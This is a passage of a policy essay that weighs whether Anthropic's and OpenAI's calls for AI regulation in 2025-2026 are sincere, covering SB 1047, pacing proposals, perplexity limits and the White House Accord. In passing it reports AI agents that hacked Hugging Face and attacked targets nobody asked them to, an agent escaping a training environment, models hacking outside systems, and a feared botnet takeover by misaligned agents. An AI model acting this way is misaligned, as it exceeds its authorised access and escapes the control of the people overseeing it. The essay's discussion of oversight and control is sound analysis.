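A second study, *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), suggests that safety work itself can hold off regulation. It borrows a distinction from research on file-sharing networks, whose designers wrote software to get around copyright law. Some technologies help a company avoid an existing law. Encryption, for example, can keep a company from reading its users' messages, which also spares it police requests to hand them over. Other technologies influence future laws. A company that develops its own safety tests becomes the expert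 on how to test, and can argue that its voluntary standards make binding ones unnecessary.

In Anthropic's response to SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had also called the science of evaluation nascent in 2023, when it urged the government to help develop that science. A developer that makes this argument can take credit for its research while citing the immaturity of that research as a reason to delay a law.

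This resembles the theory that companies behave well to prevent legislation, and is a serious problem for the idea that safety work leads a company to support regulation. But Yew and Judge don't claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone, and they describe how a technology can function rather than what its makers intend. The argument about timing may also have been correct, since tests for dangerous abilities were immature in 2024. A company's motives are easier to judge by whether it still says "too early" as testing improves. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had stopped saying this about blocking powers.

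### The charge of burdening smaller rivals

Critics of Anthropic accuse it of wanting strict rules because smaller companies can't afford them. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, told the New York Post. The story, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), also reported that some members of Congress suspected AI companies of using safety to control a market they already dominate.

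The usual reply is that the bills exempt small companies. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits in the House draft applied to four of the largest developers. According to Stan, Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to fall under the Senate bill.

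An exemption doesn't remove every burden. Many startups build on models that Meta gives away, and some feared that SB 1047 would lead Meta to stop. A company that grows past a threshold also has to pay for compliance while it is still much smaller than the leaders. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a developer that had just reached $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of sales.

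A law with fixed costs could now give Anthropic a slight advantage over mid-sized developers. But Google, Meta and Microsoft would gain at least as much, and in 2024 and 2025 they were in a much better position than Anthropic to benefit. If this advantage were worth much, they should have been the strongest supporters of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, but Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and a trade group that represents all three fought the RAISE Act.

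Those who accuse AI developers of seeking regulatory capture have interests too. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, invests in AI startups and in OpenAI, and the two men are the largest known donors to the network that opposes stricter rules. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of capture accusations from companies that stand to benefit from them, and cited a16z's as one example. Both sides are arguing for rules that would suit them, though the accusation could still be true.

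The charge is more convincing against another part of Anthropic's program. In its July statement, the company also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a competitor's model. These measures would mainly hurt Chinese developers, whose cheap models some American businesses have begun to try, and would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Anthropic justifies them on national security grounds and may well believe in them. Still, they fit the theory of raising rivals' costs much better than audits or a power to block releases do, because those would apply to Anthropic's own models.

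## Executives' calls for binding rules

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on how fast or how far AI may advance that would go well beyond any American law. Their main commercial reason was that a developer can't slow down alone without falling behind its rivals, and they said little about customers. Such calls are weaker evidence than a position on a bill, because an executive can ask for regulation in general and still oppose every specific version of it, as OpenAI has come close to doing since 2023.

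### Altman's two testimonies

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copy itself and escape. The same month, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. They thought stopping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would take "something like a global surveillance regime."

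Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that making developers get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He now preferred a light federal framework. In between, OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, which was milder than a licensing requirement.

Sales to businesses can't explain this change. OpenAI sold far more to them in 2025 than in May 2023, when it hadn't yet launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. If customers' trust gave a developer a reason to want regulation, Altman's support should have grown. Competition is a better explanation. OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023, and a licensing requirement might have slowed anyone trying to catch up, but by 2025 several rivals were close behind. Politics had changed too. The 2025 hearing was called "Winning the AI Race," and Altman may have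 adapted to his audience or changed his mind.

Later that year, OpenAI moved slightly back toward its earlier position. Its *AI progress and recommendations* asked frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself.

### What makes a statement costly

A statement is evidence of sincerity if someone who didn't mean it would have something to lose by making it. A legislator's vote can change the law, and a company that delays a product gives up sales. A speech usually has neither effect, and the speaker can take it back.

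Executives risk less by calling for a law when it is unlikely to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Executives who keep calling for strict rules after that will be more likely to face them.

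Some statements put a company at an immediate disadvantage. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company that didn't care about shared safety standards would have had little reason to publish them.

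Other statements describe sacrifices that companies aren't really making. In September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it wasn't forgoing new funding. The delay also postponed the kind of disclosure that Anthropic had to make in its S-1.

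### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case this becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including Pachocki's.

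The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it didn't commit the signers' employers to anything. Signing probably carried little personal risk, since senior executives had signed too. But many signers own shares that could lose value if development slows, and most presumably don't work in sales, so the letter is easier to explain as worry about the technology than as an attempt to please customers.

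Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the prevailing view among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, "but no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked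 computers.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

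Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output, and a joint slowdown could look like one. A developer that wants everyone to slow down may therefore need the government's help even if all its rivals are willing.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still opposed a complete pause, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable.

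Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer that wanted regulation mostly for its own protection would probably ask for the opposite, since a defense in court is one reliable benefit a company can get from a law. Amodei risks little by saying this now, but his position will be easy to check against the bills Anthropic supports next year.

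This time Anthropic did more on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Customers would hardly notice this wait, because it restricts Anthropic's use of the model rather than theirs. It is therefore unlikely to win Anthropic much business, but it could slow the company down relative to its rivals.

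### OpenAI's capability limits and how to measure them

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considered the proposal an elaborate way of saying there are no limits.

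OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. If that probability rises to one quarter, its perplexity falls to 4. A perplexity limit would prohibit developers from going below a set perplexity until their safeguards were good enough.

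Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He argued that developers could also game the measure, and that a limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out.

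Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall, so a limit might cut the speed of progress by half at most. Ivanov warned that the result may not hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed them to find other ways to improve.

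The type of limit also affects who gains commercially. Suppose one developer's models score 100 on an ability scale and a rival's score 80. If nobody may pass 110 until safety improves, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. If everyone may add only 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead. A leading company should therefore prefer limits on speed, like those Amodei proposed, and a trailing company should prefer fixed thresholds, like OpenAI's. But the two companies were close enough in late 2026 that this reasoning gives only weak evidence of their motives.

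OpenAI has also paused work unilaterally. Constantin reports that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost," after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier work because of the Hugging Face hack.

| Proposal | What the company does alone | What depends on its rivals or on governments |
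|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Gives outside evaluators employee-like access | Common standards, limits on pace, talks with authoritarian governments |
| Anthropic, November | Delays a training run by at least six weeks and waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | Legal speed limits and pacing for all frontier developers |
| OpenAI, November | Published its perplexity figures, after pausing some training in September | Capability limits shared by all frontier developers |

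The steps Anthropic and OpenAI would take on their own last days or weeks, while the measures that could slow them for years depend on everyone else. Both companies have also promised much more. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, and OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. These promises do little to constrain the companies for now, because each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

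### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. Basu described the accord as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* listed internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also listed protections against AI systems getting access they weren't meant to have, and reported that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

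Trump called the accord "morally binding," which means breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. It goes further than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did at first, because outsiders will check the companies' work. But the nuclear operators' program worked partly because a federal agency could shut down a plant, and the accord has no comparable enforcement.

The signatories and the government disagreed about whether the accord was a substitute for a law. David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Amodei called the accord "a start." The text refers to future "laws or regulations," and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

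The accord could help or hinder a law on audits. Companies that already pay an auditor have less reason to fight a bill requiring one, but legislators may also see less need for the bill. The accord is no substitute for stricter measures, since press accounts of it mention no power to block a release and no limit on pace. Two months after signing it, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for measures that went beyond it.

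### Customers or rivals?

In 2026, executives who called for binding rules mostly talked about rivals, as one would expect if they feared being undercut. If trust in safety had driven their calls, they would probably have argued mainly that customers want safer models and that regulation would help customers choose.

In his September essay, Amodei blamed "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives," for making the dangers worse. He promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He mentioned customers only in passing in his account of the race to the top. OpenAI argued for shared rules so that cautious developers aren't left behind. When it discussed AI from a commercial perspective in its November proposal, it said that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of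 power.

Executives mentioned trust more often when discussing voluntary measures than binding rules. At the signing of the accord, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "safety is how trust is earned," and Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so it gains when people trust AI in general. Lehane was an exception, because he supported legislation by arguing that strong safeguards help adoption.

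These are only a handful of statements, and executives choose their words carefully. Critics had often accused Amodei of regulatory capture, so he would have been unwise to write that a law would help Claude's sales. Statements about rivals are also ambiguous, because they could come from a company that would fall too far behind if it alone were careful, or from one that hopes to hold a competitor back.

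Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Altman and Elon Musk reacted favorably to Amodei's September plan. Musk's reaction counts against the second explanation. If pacing mainly protected the leader, he should have objected, since xAI had far fewer business customers than Anthropic or OpenAI. But all three executives may have found it easy to praise a plan that no government was about to adopt. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in his reply, supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation.

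The Trump administration had a different objection, which Axios quoted in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asked Congress for three bills to that end, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

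### Who should set the pace?

Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes but shouldn't set the rules. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make other developers adopt testing and audits that Anthropic already has. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way, and its abandoned promise to pause gives him some reason to expect this.

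Karpf was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also thought pay would be a problem, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for a job at the company, while evaluators paid as well as the staff would depend on money from the company's own backers. He expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

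This objection is strong against evaluators whom a company invites and can dismiss, but weaker against a law requiring them, which Amodei also asked for. Stanton reports that Amodei's November essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has already criticized Anthropic's risk reports in public, though it had no power to make the company change anything. A law could fix part of this problem by letting a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on every developer.

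Karpf's claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic is also too broad, because a mandatory limit on how fast AI can improve AI would restrict the work that the company's business plan depends on.

More cynical critics charge that these warnings are marketing, since a product that might escape human control sounds powerful. The timing gives this charge some support. Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, noted that Pachocki's September essay, which asked for mandatory safety standards, came days after OpenAI launched Astra with confident claims about its abilities. Anthropic's first pacing essay appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if someone else were in charge of it. Basu reported that on the day the accord was signed, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed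 internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Marketing doesn't explain why a company would give competitors useful data or start training its next model six weeks late, though it can explain a frightening essay. Such essays are also risky marketing for a company that sells to banks, whose security staff may not want software that its own maker describes as hard to control. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" to stay true to its mission. Outsiders can confirm some of this, such as the months when it held back the first Claude. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.
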